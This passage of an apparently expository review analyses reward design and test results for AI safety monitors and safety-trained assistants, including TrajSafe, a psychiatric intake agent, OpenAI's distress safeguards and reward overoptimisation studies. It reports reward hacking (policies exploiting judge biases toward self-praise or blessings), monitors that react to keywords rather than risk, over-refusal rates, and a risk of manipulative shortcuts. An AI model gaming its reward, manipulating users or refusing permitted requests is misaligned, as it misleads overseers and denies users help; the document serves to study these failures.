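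Sharing turns also helps with credit assignment, even though the GRPO-style update uses only one reward per conversation. Suppose half of the conversations begin with one piece of advice and have an average reward of 0.8, while the other half begin with a different piece and average 0.4. On balance, the update makes the first piece of advice more likely, even if some of the conversations that began with it went badly.

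### What the reward pays for

The reward for a finished conversation is

R = 0.5(1 − h) + 0.5s

where h is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, supplied by a classifier called HarmAug-Guard, and s scores how sparingly the monitor intervened. If the goal is benign, s is 1 for complete silence. Otherwise it is 0.3 × (T − n)/T, where T is the number of turns and n the number of interventions. If the goal is malicious, s is 0 for silence and 1 for one or two interventions, and each further intervention takes off 0.3 until s reaches 0.

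The table gives the reward for a conversation of four turns.

| Interventions | Malicious goal, h = 0.1 | Benign goal, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

On a benign goal, the first false alarm adds a penalty of 0.39 and the second adds less than 0.04. Once the monitor has wrongly interrupted a novelist, it therefore has almost no incentive to avoid interrupting her again during the conversation. Setting s to (T − n)/T would make the penalty 0.125 for every false alarm, but this would greatly reduce the penalty for the first one.

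The malicious column has a different fault, which is that half of the reward depends on whether the monitor intervened, even if the intervention made no difference. When the assistant handles the conversation well unaided and the score is 0.1, the reward is only 0.45, and one unnecessary piece of advice would raise it to 0.95. A monitor that intervenes once and fails completely (h = 1) earns 0.5, the same as one that stays silent while the assistant does everything right (h = 0).

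The reward also implies how likely malice must be before the monitor should first intervene. If its advice would cut h from 0.9 to 0.1, intervening raises the reward by 0.9 when the goal is malicious and lowers it by 0.39 when the goal is benign, so the threshold is a 30% chance of malice. If the advice would not change h, the threshold rises only to 44%. Probabilities this high are common in training, where half of the goals are malicious, but rare on a public service.

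The formula does not include helpfulness. If the assistant refuses a harmless request and the monitor stays silent, the reward is still 1, the maximum.

### What happened in the tests

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios that it had not met in training, with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, playing the user. The harm score is the share of malicious conversations in which the assistant wrote something harmful. Over-refusal is the share of benign conversations in which it refused. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant:

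| Safeguard | Harm score | Malicious turns interrupted | Over-refusal | Benign turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | – | 8.90% | – |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, checking user messages | 29.55% | 76.04% | 55.48% | 23.24% |
| Monitor with a prompt but no training | 54.55% | 80.00% | 34.25% | 94.25% |
| Monitor after the warm start only | 40.91% | 70.45% | 15.07% | 22.62% |
| TrajSafe | 9.85% | 40.35% | 11.64% | 5.41% |

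GPT-oss-safeguard is an open classifier from OpenAI, and in this test it triggered a fixed warning to the assistant. It prevented harm better than the other existing safeguards, but it also led the assistant to refuse more than half of the benign users. TrajSafe reduced the number of harmful conversations from 114 to 13 and added only four refusals, which could be due to chance.

The monitor also worked with assistants it had never trained with. For Qwen3-4B, the harm score fell from 42.42% to 0.76%, while over-refusal rose from 21.23% to 21.92%. For GPT-5-mini, the harm score fell from 14.39% (19 conversations) to 0.76% (one conversation), while over-refusal rose from 12.33% to 15.07%.

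Reinforcement learning clearly improved the monitor. The warm-start monitor interrupted far more often than TrajSafe but prevented less harm. With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning without branches cut the harm score from 40.91% to 20.45%, and adding branches cut it to 9.85%. With GPT-5-mini, the same three scores were 5.30%, 3.03% and 0.76%, which correspond to seven, four and one conversations, too few to show much about branching.

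The interruption rates fit the reward closely. If the test conversations were about as long as the plans, at 4.2 turns, TrajSafe intervened about 1.7 times per malicious conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4 times with Qwen3-4B and 1.1 times with GPT-5-mini. All three averages lie between one and two, where s is highest. GPT-5-mini wrote nothing harmful in 113 of the 132 conversations without a monitor, so most of the advice it received was probably unnecessary. A good monitor might also intervene once whenever a request looks bad, so the fit with the reward is only suggestive.

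The 5.41% interruption rate on benign turns is harder to interpret, because it could mean that about a fifth of benign users were interrupted once or that about a twentieth were interrupted at every turn. The penalty for a repeated false alarm is small, so it is worth checking for the second pattern.

Guo and colleagues also tested tasks from AgentHarm, a separate collection of malicious requests for AI agents, with plans written by a different model. The harm score fell from 73.08% to 15.38% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 38.46% to 7.69% for Qwen3-4B. With GPT-oss-safeguard, the scores were 32.69% and 15.38%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 52 scenarios, but the differences are large.

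The monitor also slows the assistant down. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average turn took 12.9 seconds instead of 9.6, an increase of 34%, while GPT-oss-safeguard added 90%.

### Recognising intent or recognising the dataset

HarmAmp's malicious and benign scenarios come from different collections in both training and testing. A monitor could therefore do well partly by learning the typical style of OR-Bench requests. The AgentHarm results are some evidence against this, but they cover only malicious users.

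TrajSafe seems more prone to needless intervention on ordinary exam questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it intervened on 12.9% of questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and on 17.8% in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Both rates are more than twice the rate for benign conversations, even though those conversations began with requests that look risky. In some MMLU questions, the monitor treated a made-up medical case as a real patient's and advised the assistant to defer to a specialist. Accuracy changed little, falling from 68.7% to 68.3% on MMLU and rising from 40.3% to 40.8% on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA gain apparently arose because the monitor discourages sweeping claims, which corrected some stereotypes.

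A monitor may also rely on keywords as a shortcut. *PASTABench* (2026) tested 16 language models as monitors for AI agents and found that many reacted to alarming words rather than to the risk itself. When the researchers removed explicit danger words, the safety mechanisms of open models largely failed. TrajSafe is built on an open model, so it may miss cases like the man with the running club, who uses no such words.

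One remedy is to train on pairs that differ only in the detail that matters. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor for AI agents partly on unsafe tasks, each paired with a harmless task that has the same goal and beginning but differs in a single permission, recipient or action. In a test on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe attempts at the same task, StepSafe judged both attempts correctly in 75.5% of pairs and flagged both in 16.5%. For HarmAmp, a harmless version of the man's conversation could come from a friend whom the runner has asked to join her.

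### When to step in

The timing of an intervention affects TrajSafe's reward only through its effect on harm. Gu and colleagues argue that a single reward for a whole trajectory is a poor way to teach timing because of the credit-assignment problem.

Their alternative scores each decision by how far the danger has developed. Before any sign of risk, continuing earns 1 and anything else loses 1. Once the risk is visible but the agent hasn't yet broken a rule, asking a question earns 1, stopping earns 0.5 and continuing loses 1. At the last step where intervening can still prevent the harm, stopping earns 1 and the other choices lose 1. Training compares each decision only with alternatives at the same step.

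The evidence for this scheme is modest. Gu and colleagues trained the same model with different ways of assigning credit and scored each result by adding the percentage of unsafe tasks caught to the percentage of safe tasks left alone, then subtracting 100. Training with one reward per trajectory scored 39.6, and the new scheme scored 41.2. The share of unsafe tasks that the monitor failed to stop in time fell from 31.5% to 26.4%, but the share of safe tasks left alone also fell, from 73.4% to 70.1%. The new scheme therefore mostly trades more false alarms for fewer misses. TrajSafe's branches already compare alternatives at the same turn, so the criticism applies less to TrajSafe than to ordinary GRPO.

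StepSafe also learns from recordings, and its run ends as soon as it asks a question or stops, so it never receives an answer. The value of asking comes from labels that another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote in advance. TrajSafe can learn from what follows a question, though only with a simulated user.

Good timing is difficult for all of these systems. The best model in *PASTABench* intervened at the ideal moment 40.74% of the time. The finished version of StepSafe intervened at the last preventable step, or one step earlier, in 59.1% of unsafe tasks.

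### Simpler monitors

A learned monitor should also beat a well-chosen threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a classifier's safety score falls below a value λ. The designer scores n harmless conversations and picks the highest λ for which

(n × r + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where r is the share of those conversations that trigger an alarm and ε is the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. With 999 conversations and a limit of 1%, at most nine may trigger one. This keeps the expected false-alarm rate within the limit as long as future conversations resemble the sample.

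TrajSafe has no such guarantee. But how well the threshold works depends on the classifier it uses. With a general-purpose classifier, the method caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in a dataset of recorded attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. With a classifier trained for the purpose, it caught nearly all the harmful conversations in another dataset. Guo and colleagues ran the existing classifiers at their standard settings, so nobody knows how much of TrajSafe's lead would remain against a threshold tuned to the same false-alarm rate and linked to the same kinds of advice.

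Forecasting also takes less compute. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, without reinforcement learning, to estimate whether a conversation will turn harmful in the next three turns. It predicted 88.3% of failures, 2.41 turns ahead on average, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. It added about 48 milliseconds, or 1.4%, to each turn.

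A warning two turns ahead would leave time to ask a question. In live attacks on three chatbots, however, acting on the warnings reduced the attackers' success only from 71.5% to 45.9%. Two of the four attack methods were new to the network, which may explain part of the gap. These figures can't be fairly compared with TrajSafe's, because the attacks and chatbots were mostly different. The forecast also doesn't show which response would work.

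### Monitoring the assistant or retraining it

A developer can train the assistant itself to be safer instead of adding a monitor. Guo and colleagues compared TrajSafe with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B that its makers trained for safety. MultiChallenge, in the table, tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns.

| Assistant | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
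| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 38.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-4B with TrajSafe | 71.9% | 42.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 63.1% | 34.8% | 35.9% |

The retrained model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, lost nine points on MMLU and more than ten on MultiChallenge, while the monitor caused very little loss. Guo and colleagues give no HarmAmp harm score for the retrained model, so their comparison covers capability losses but not safety gains.

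The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the model's makers, shows smaller losses in test scores. The reward was a helpfulness score, capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe reply. Without the model's optional step of reasoning before it answers, scores on tests of science, maths, coding and general chat rose or fell by at most 1.3 points. With reasoning, the largest loss was 4.7 points, on a science test. The report does not include MMLU, so its results can't be used to check the nine-point loss.

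The reward needed a helpfulness score because an earlier version of that model, rewarded for safety alone, refused 96.6% of requests, though a classifier rated 100% of its replies safe. With the full reward, the refusal rate was 5.3%, lower than before any safety training.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained on single prompts, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do well when a user spreads a harmful project over several messages. A fairer comparison would be to train the assistant on HarmAmp's conversations and then measure both harm and capability. The monitor would still have the practical advantage that an operator can replace it without changing the assistant. The advantage of safety training is that it stays in the weights unless somebody removes it, whereas anybody who downloads an open model can run it without the monitor.

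### Who the users were

Guo and colleagues deserve credit for using different judge models for training and testing. HarmAug-Guard supplied the reward, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, supplied the harm scores. A monitor that had only learned HarmAug-Guard's blind spots would probably have scored worse under WildGuard.

WildGuard may still be lenient. In the Qwen team's tests, it rated 98.1% of the replies Qwen3-4B-SafeRL gave without reasoning as safe, while a large language model rated 86.5% as safe. If the same gap applies to HarmAmp, TrajSafe's remaining harm is higher than 0.76%.

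The tests of TrajSafe use simulated users who follow a plan written in advance. A real attacker who received a refusal might lie about their purpose, split the project between two chatbots or come back the next day. Each test is also a single session, and the monitor would lose everything it had learned about a user who started a new chat. Guo and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest having people of varying skill attack the system.

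The training also depends on labels for people's intentions, which real conversations don't have. Someone would have to label the intentions of strangers before the monitor could be trained on recorded conversations, and a wrong label would reverse the monitor's incentive to stay silent.

A low harm score means that the assistant wrote little that a classifier considers harmful. None of the scores measures what happens to people, including whether the runner is any safer, since that depends on what the man does next.

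The reward can favor the wrong action when a user is at risk. TrajSafe's actions include asking about a user's situation and passing a request to a specialist, which might be what the woman with the letter needs. But her requests are harmless, so her goal would presumably be labeled benign. The monitor would then receive a reward of 1.00 for staying silent while the assistant wrote the letter, and 0.61 for asking her what was going on.

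## Training an assistant to notice and act on danger to the user

In a study led from Google DeepMind, Schmidgall and colleagues rewarded an agent for asking about a user's own safety, which TrajSafe's reward discourages, and penalised it for missing danger or responding too weakly. The agent conducts psychiatric intake interviews by text. It takes the patient's history, then submits possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a judgement of how urgently the patient needs care.

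### Patients who hold things back

The training patients were all artificial. For each one, a program randomly picked a diagnosis and a main complaint, favoring common ones, and then picked an identity, including personality traits and how much effort the patient puts into replying. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rest, including the symptoms, the correct diagnosis and the recommended treatment. Harder cases included complications, such as a patient who expresses distress only through bodily complaints. Automated checks rejected cases that contradicted themselves or revealed a hidden fact in the patient's opening statement.

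Of 50,000 attempts, 48,243 passed. Clinicians did not review them individually, so the "correct" answers in training are a language model's answers.

Psychiatrists reviewed the test scenarios, including one in which the user, Connor, withholds information. He is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer wants psychiatric clearance after he sent strange emails to the executives. He talks freely about work but doesn't mention that he sleeps one or two hours a night unless the agent asks about sleep. He reveals that he started high-dose steroids two weeks ago, and that he feels pressure in his chest, only after the agent has acknowledged his frustration and explained why it is asking medical questions. An agent that works through a checklist without first winning his trust will miss both the steroids, which caused his mania, and the chest pressure, which needs urgent attention.

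A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the patient in two steps. It first assesses the agent's last message and updates the patient's mood and reliability, for example from anxious to frustrated, or from telling the truth to playing things down. It then writes a reply to fit. Each interview starts with a random mood and reliability, so the agent can't succeed by learning a single script. What earns the patient's trust still depends partly on the simulator's assumptions.

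### From a rubric to a reward

After each interview, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the agent against a clinical rubric that covers diagnosis, management, communication, psychiatric assessment and record-keeping. If c is that score, from 0 to 1, the reward is

R = 3c − F₁ − F₂ − E

with a floor of −6 and a ceiling of 3. F₁ covers clinical errors. Recommending a treatment that is dangerous for this patient costs 3 points, and inventing facts or settling on a diagnosis too early costs 2. F₂ covers safety failures, with 2 points for missing a warning sign, 1.5 for leaving out a critical question and 1.5 for under-triage, which means failing to escalate a case that needs urgent help. Only the largest penalty in each group counts. E covers technical errors and excessive length.

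The agent interviews the same simulated patient several times, and GRPO compares the complete interviews. The table shows four invented interviews with a suicidal patient, with F₁ and E set to zero.

| Interview | Rubric score (c) | Safety penalty (F₂) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about suicide at once, gets a denial and recommends a routine appointment | 0.4 | 2 | −0.8 | −1.08 |
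| Stays warm throughout but never asks | 0.6 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.58 |
| Learns of a suicide plan but recommends a routine appointment | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.08 |
| Builds trust, learns of the plan and recommends emergency care | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | +1.58 |

Training makes the agent much more likely to repeat the interview that ended in emergency care. It also slightly reinforces the one that sent a patient with a suicide plan to a routine appointment, because that interview scored above the group's average. As the agent improves, the average should rise above that score, and training would then discourage the same interview.

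The reward penalizes under-triage much more than needless escalation. Sending somebody to an emergency department needlessly has no separate penalty and lowers the reward only through the rubric score. If the seven management items in the standard rubric count equally, the urgency item is worth about 0.12 points of reward, compared with 1.5 for under-triage. By the threshold formula, the agent should then escalate whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 7%. This figure is rough, because training used a more detailed version of the rubric and a needless escalation could lower other items too. A low threshold makes sense in a clinic where a psychiatrist checks the result, but it would produce a lot of false alarms in a general chatbot.

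### The blinded comparison

Schmidgall and colleagues tested the trained agent against its base model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, giving both the same instructions. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, one psychiatrist played the same patient twice, at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which system was replying. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts, also blind.

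The trained agent got the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7% (95% confidence interval 64.0% to 86.6%). Different psychiatrists scored the two transcripts in each pair, so this was not a direct preference. Some of the differences within pairs must come from one scorer being stricter than another, but this applies equally to both systems.

| Measure | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
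| **Psychiatrists scoring 60 interviews per system** | | |
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 127 simulated intakes** | | |
| At least one critical question left out | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 256 adversarial cases** | | |
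| Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning signs | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Dangerous treatment for this patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the starting point was low. A score of 3 on the clinical skills scale means "satisfactory". The trained agent failed to recommend comprehensive treatment in more than half of its 60 interviews. It recommended something inappropriate in seven, compared with 12 for the base model, a difference that could be due to chance.

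Training helped in both simulated and human tests, but the fully simulated test made the effect look three times as large. Schmidgall and colleagues measured the effect in three ways on the same 60 scenarios, each time dividing the average improvement by how much the improvement varied between pairs. The result was 0.71 when psychiatrists played the patients and scored the transcripts, 1.48 when Gemini scored those same transcripts, and 2.11 when Gemini scored transcripts with simulated patients. Each scenario's improvement in the fully simulated test was almost uncorrelated with its improvement in the psychiatrists' test (a correlation of 0.09).

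Some of the exaggeration probably comes from using Gemini 3.1 Pro for both the training reward and the main automated tests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored the 127 simulated intakes instead, the trained agent's lead fell from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Communication shows the problem most clearly. It had the biggest simulated gain of any category, from 0.32 to 0.83, but the trained agent's communication score with a simulated patient was almost unrelated to its score with a human playing the same patient. This is partly because the simulated scores were bunched near the top. The psychiatrists playing patients rated the trained agent higher on empathy, at 3.39 out of 5 compared with 2.89. Their ratings on a general patient questionnaire rose only from 2.79 to 3.01, which could be due to chance.

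### What the agent still missed

For the adversarial test, two panels of experts agreed on 21 safety risks and 18 skills for handling them. The risks include patients hiding a crisis, inventing symptoms to get drugs, claiming false medical credentials or refusing a referral. The researchers wrote 256 cases from these lists, most of them difficult, and ran them without any outside safety filter.

Training cut under-triage from 78 cases to 33 and missed warning signs from 28 to 16. The remaining 33 under-triaged cases are 12.9% of all 256 cases, but under-triage is possible only when the patient needs urgent care. A case about a false credential, for example, may contain no emergency. If only half of the cases involved an emergency, the trained agent failed to escalate about a quarter of those.

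The agent failed most notably when patients hid a crisis behind ordinary bodily complaints. Some mentioned having the means to kill themselves while telling what sounded like a routine medical story. In a hypothetical example, a man asks about his bad back, describes years of treatment and says in passing that he never finished his old prescriptions. An agent can give correct advice about back pain but miss that he still has the pills and plans to kill himself.

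The training mixture may have contributed to this. General medical consultations made up 35% of it, partly so that the agent could still recognise physical illnesses that look psychiatric, such as an overactive thyroid that resembles anxiety. But to catch the hidden crises, the agent must suspect the opposite, that a physical complaint hides a psychiatric emergency. Adversarial cases made up only 2% of the mixture, though the ordinary psychiatric scenarios could also contain indirect signs of a crisis. Schmidgall and colleagues did not test whether a different mixture would help.

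The trained agent also left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of the ordinary simulated intakes. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each scenario's checklist has several items and missing any one counts. Connor's checklist, for example, includes his night-time share trading as well as his chest symptoms. But a missed question can also hide a fact that would have changed the diagnosis or the urgency.

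The three adversarial failure rates also don't count patients whom the agent sent to urgent care needlessly. An agent that learned to escalate nearly everyone would have very little under-triage, and the reward's low threshold somewhat encourages escalation. The psychiatrists rated the trained agent's management plans more appropriate overall (3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18), which is some reassurance, but those ratings cover different cases and combine urgency with everything else in the plan.

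Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that the agent is not ready to work alone and needs safeguards outside the learned policy. They propose, among other safeguards, a checklist that prevents the interview from ending until the agent has asked the required safety questions. This amounts to removing an action from A(s), as the fixed limits on ending a chat do. The checklist would ensure that the agent asks the man with the bad back about suicide, but he might still deny having suicidal thoughts if the agent had not earned his trust.

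### Eight turns and sixty turns

When psychiatrists played the patients, interviews lasted a median of 8 turns with the base model and 60 with the trained agent. A quarter of the trained agent's interviews had 10 turns or fewer, a quarter had at least 102, and the longest had 165.

The reward included a penalty for length. An interview lost nothing below 30 turns, between 0.1 and 1 point from turn 30 to turn 40, and a flat 1 point for any length beyond that. Leaving out a critical question lost 1.5 points and settling on a diagnosis too early lost 2, so a 100-turn interview that covered everything would score higher than a short one that missed a critical question.

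But with simulated patients in the same 60 scenarios, the agent's median was 16 turns, well before the penalty starts. The human sessions may have been longer because the psychiatrists revealed less in each message than the simulator did, which would fit what Zhou and colleagues found about simulated customers who gave all their information at once. The two settings also used different interfaces, and Schmidgall and colleagues did not separate the effect of the interface from that of the patient.

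They did check whether pairs with larger increases in length also had larger increases in score. For the psychiatrists' scores, the correlation was 0.18 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.43), so there may be no relationship. For Gemini's scores of the same transcripts, it was 0.41 (0.19 to 0.60). Longer interviews can deserve higher scores because they uncover more. But Gemini supplied the reward, and its scores seem to have depended more on length than the psychiatrists' did, which is a reason to suspect that the reward favoured longer interviews.

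This check can't show how much of the improvement came from longer conversations alone. The base model often stopped before it had asked everything it needed to, and an instruction to continue for at least 20 turns might have closed part of the gap without reinforcement learning. The study did not test this. It also did not test a version of the model fine-tuned on the rubric without conversations, which Schmidgall and colleagues suggest for future work.

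The length of the conversation also matters to the patient. The psychiatrists had agreed to take part in a study, but somebody in distress may not answer 60 messages. A person who leaves at turn 12, for example, would miss a question about suicide that comes at turn 40.

### From an interview to an ordinary conversation

A person starting a psychiatric intake expects questions about sleep, drugs and suicide. The intake agent has instructions to ask them and to escalate any acute risk. It can look up a patient profile, and it must submit a level of urgency before it finishes. A chatbot asked for help with a letter has no such instructions, profile or required rating, and its user doesn't expect those questions, so it first has to decide whether to ask anything.

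The intake agent could not learn to make that decision because its simulated users had all come for a medical or psychiatric consultation, so it was always right to ask about their private lives. An ordinary chatbot mostly talks to people who want a recipe or a paragraph rewritten. If it copied the intake agent's policy, it would question the emigrants as thoroughly as the people in danger. Training the chatbot to decide when to ask would require many conversations in which a personal question is unwelcome, and a penalty for asking one.

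The study does support the narrower claim that reinforcement learning in simulation can make a model better at questioning people once there is good reason to ask, and that some of that improvement carries over to conversations with humans. A developer could train one policy to decide when to raise the subject and another to handle the conversation that follows. The woman would get ordinary help with her phone contract, and the second policy would take over only if her messages together gave enough cause for concern.

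Schmidgall and colleagues warn that an agent trained to overcome a patient's guardedness could learn manipulative shortcuts. Psychiatrists playing a role would struggle to detect these because they have no secrets of their own at stake.

### EmoAgent and EmoGuard

EmoAgent, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to measure how a conversation affects the user, whereas the intake study scores what the agent does. As Suhas and colleagues describe it, virtual users talk to popular chatbots that play fictional characters. Three psychiatric scales then measure the virtual users' condition: the PHQ-9 for depression, the PDI for delusional beliefs and the PANSS for symptoms of psychosis. The virtual users deteriorated in 34.4% of the conversations.

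EmoGuard is the part of the framework meant to prevent this deterioration. Suhas and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the rate of deterioration, but they give no figure. They describe it as a safety intervention and do not mention reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence for learned intervention policies. It does suggest that changing a chatbot's side of the conversation can change how a simulated user ends up.

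A change in symptoms measures user wellbeing more directly than a rating of the chatbot's replies does, so it would make an appealing reward. But here a language model answers as the user, and *The Average Patient* found that models answer the PHQ-9 quite differently from real people. A virtual user might also get worse over a long conversation because the model playing it has settled into its role. Interpreting the 34.4% would require knowing how often the same virtual users deteriorate after talking to somebody harmless.

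### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI has described several safeguards for users in distress, and only some involve training the model that writes the replies. The table shows how each one applies to the woman with the letter.

| Safeguard | How OpenAI describes it | What it could do for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches ChatGPT to recognise distress and use earlier context | Lead ChatGPT to ask about the letter |
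| Blocking classifiers | Stop replies that go against the model's safety training | Probably nothing, since the letter contains nothing forbidden |
| Routing | Moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones | Give her a more careful model, if something marks the conversation as sensitive |
| Safety summaries | Carry short notes about serious risks into later chats | Add something she said last week |
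| Human review | Assesses serious cases before anyone contacts a third party | Notify a friend, if she has set up Trusted Contact |

These safeguards can compensate for one another's failures, but this makes it hard to tell which one is responsible when ChatGPT responds well. An improvement in live conversations could come from a better model or from sending more people to a safer model.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also admitted that classifiers sometimes failed to block a reply because they rated it as less serious than it was. The company was adjusting the classifiers' thresholds, which can change what users see without changing the model.

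OpenAI's next big update, which the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025, changed the model itself. OpenAI started with written guides that define good and bad responses to psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. Clinicians wrote ideal replies and rated the models' answers, and OpenAI then trained the model further. OpenAI doesn't name the training algorithm or specify a reward. It may have trained the model to imitate the clinicians' replies, used their ratings to train a reward model, or done both.

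In automated tests on difficult conversations, the updated model complied with OpenAI's guides in 91% of replies about suicide and self-harm, 92% about psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 97% about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because the clinicians' figures are relative to GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so a 97% score probably reflects compliance with the guides more than what clinicians would approve.

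OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations that it selected because failure was likely. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) then announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but gives almost no detail about how they work.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed conversations in which each request looks harmless and the danger becomes clear only over time. It trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people without a safe response.

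The safety summaries extend this to separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes brief factual notes about serious risks, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant. If the woman had said last week that she couldn't go on, a note of that would make the letter much more worrying. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

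The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that mistakes a character's suicidal thoughts for the novelist's own could make ChatGPT treat her warily in chat after chat, and she might never learn why. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in ordinary conversations. This is reassuring for most users, but a rare mistake about one person would barely change an average over everyday chats.

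OpenAI has also disclosed little about how it trained this update. It says the work builds on safe completions, whose published reward scored only single replies. It has not said whether it now scores whole conversations, or whether its reward would favour a question that seems awkward at first but helps ten turns later.

Google DeepMind's intake study is much more open and gives a reward formula, a list of penalties and the proportions of the training mixture. But it describes a research prototype and does not cover how Google trains the Gemini app for people in distress. Anthropic forbids Claude to end a chat with somebody who may be at imminent risk, but this rule governs the use of one tool and does not explain how Claude learns to recognise that risk.

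## How the policy can serve its reward and fail the user

In Google DeepMind's intake study, the trained agent's improvement was about twice as large when rated by Gemini, which had supplied the reward, as when rated by psychiatrists. The training still helped, but a policy trained on a proxy signal for long enough can keep raising that signal after users have stopped benefiting, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

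### Why the score can rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" model in place of human raters, because measuring overoptimisation with people would require a great many ratings. The gold model labelled which of two replies was better, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then trained a language model to score well with a proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

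The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting version (it is the square root of the KL divergence between the two), and α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4, the whole gain has gone. Proxies did better with more training data, and those with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

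For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to be worse among the replies that training favours. For example, a judge model that scores ordinary replies accurately might badly overrate one that offers only sympathy, because such replies were rare until training began to produce them. Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, choosing higher-scoring replies still improves quality, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

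Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with medical questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, scoring each answer against a rubric (a weighted list of criteria). Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of hard health questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

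The sign to look for is one judge's score rising while the other's falls. A constant difference in generosity between the judges can't cause that, but it could explain a gap between their scores, so the gap alone proves little.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues left a random selection of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single trick would always raise it. With about half left out, the average late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2%, but the peak hardly changed. Stopping the original run at its peak would have done at least as well, although a single best result is partly luck, and the developer needs a second, trusted judge to find it.

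Developers also limit how far the policy can drift from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing drift worked much like stopping training early. The penalty reduced how far the model drifted but did not improve its quality at a given amount of drift.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a proxy can support. In their model, the real gain is roughly proportional to

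√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds ln M, further drift brings no further gain and risks a loss. Ignoring constants, going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 5.7 to 12.6. A thousand times more data therefore supports only about 2.2 times the drift and 1.5 times the gain.

The formula fitted the experiments well, but they scored single replies rather than whole conversations. If the formula also holds for conversations, a proxy trained on a few hundred clinicians' judgements can support only small changes to the starting model. If that model handles crises badly, staying close to it preserves its faults.

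### Wording that the judge overrates

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward to study how a policy exploits a judge's bias toward certain wording (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They added 0.5 to the judge's normal score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. In six of eight combinations of bias and task, the model learned to produce the feature while its normal score levelled off or fell.

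Ordinary training on health questions raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for blessings, the score rose only to 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.
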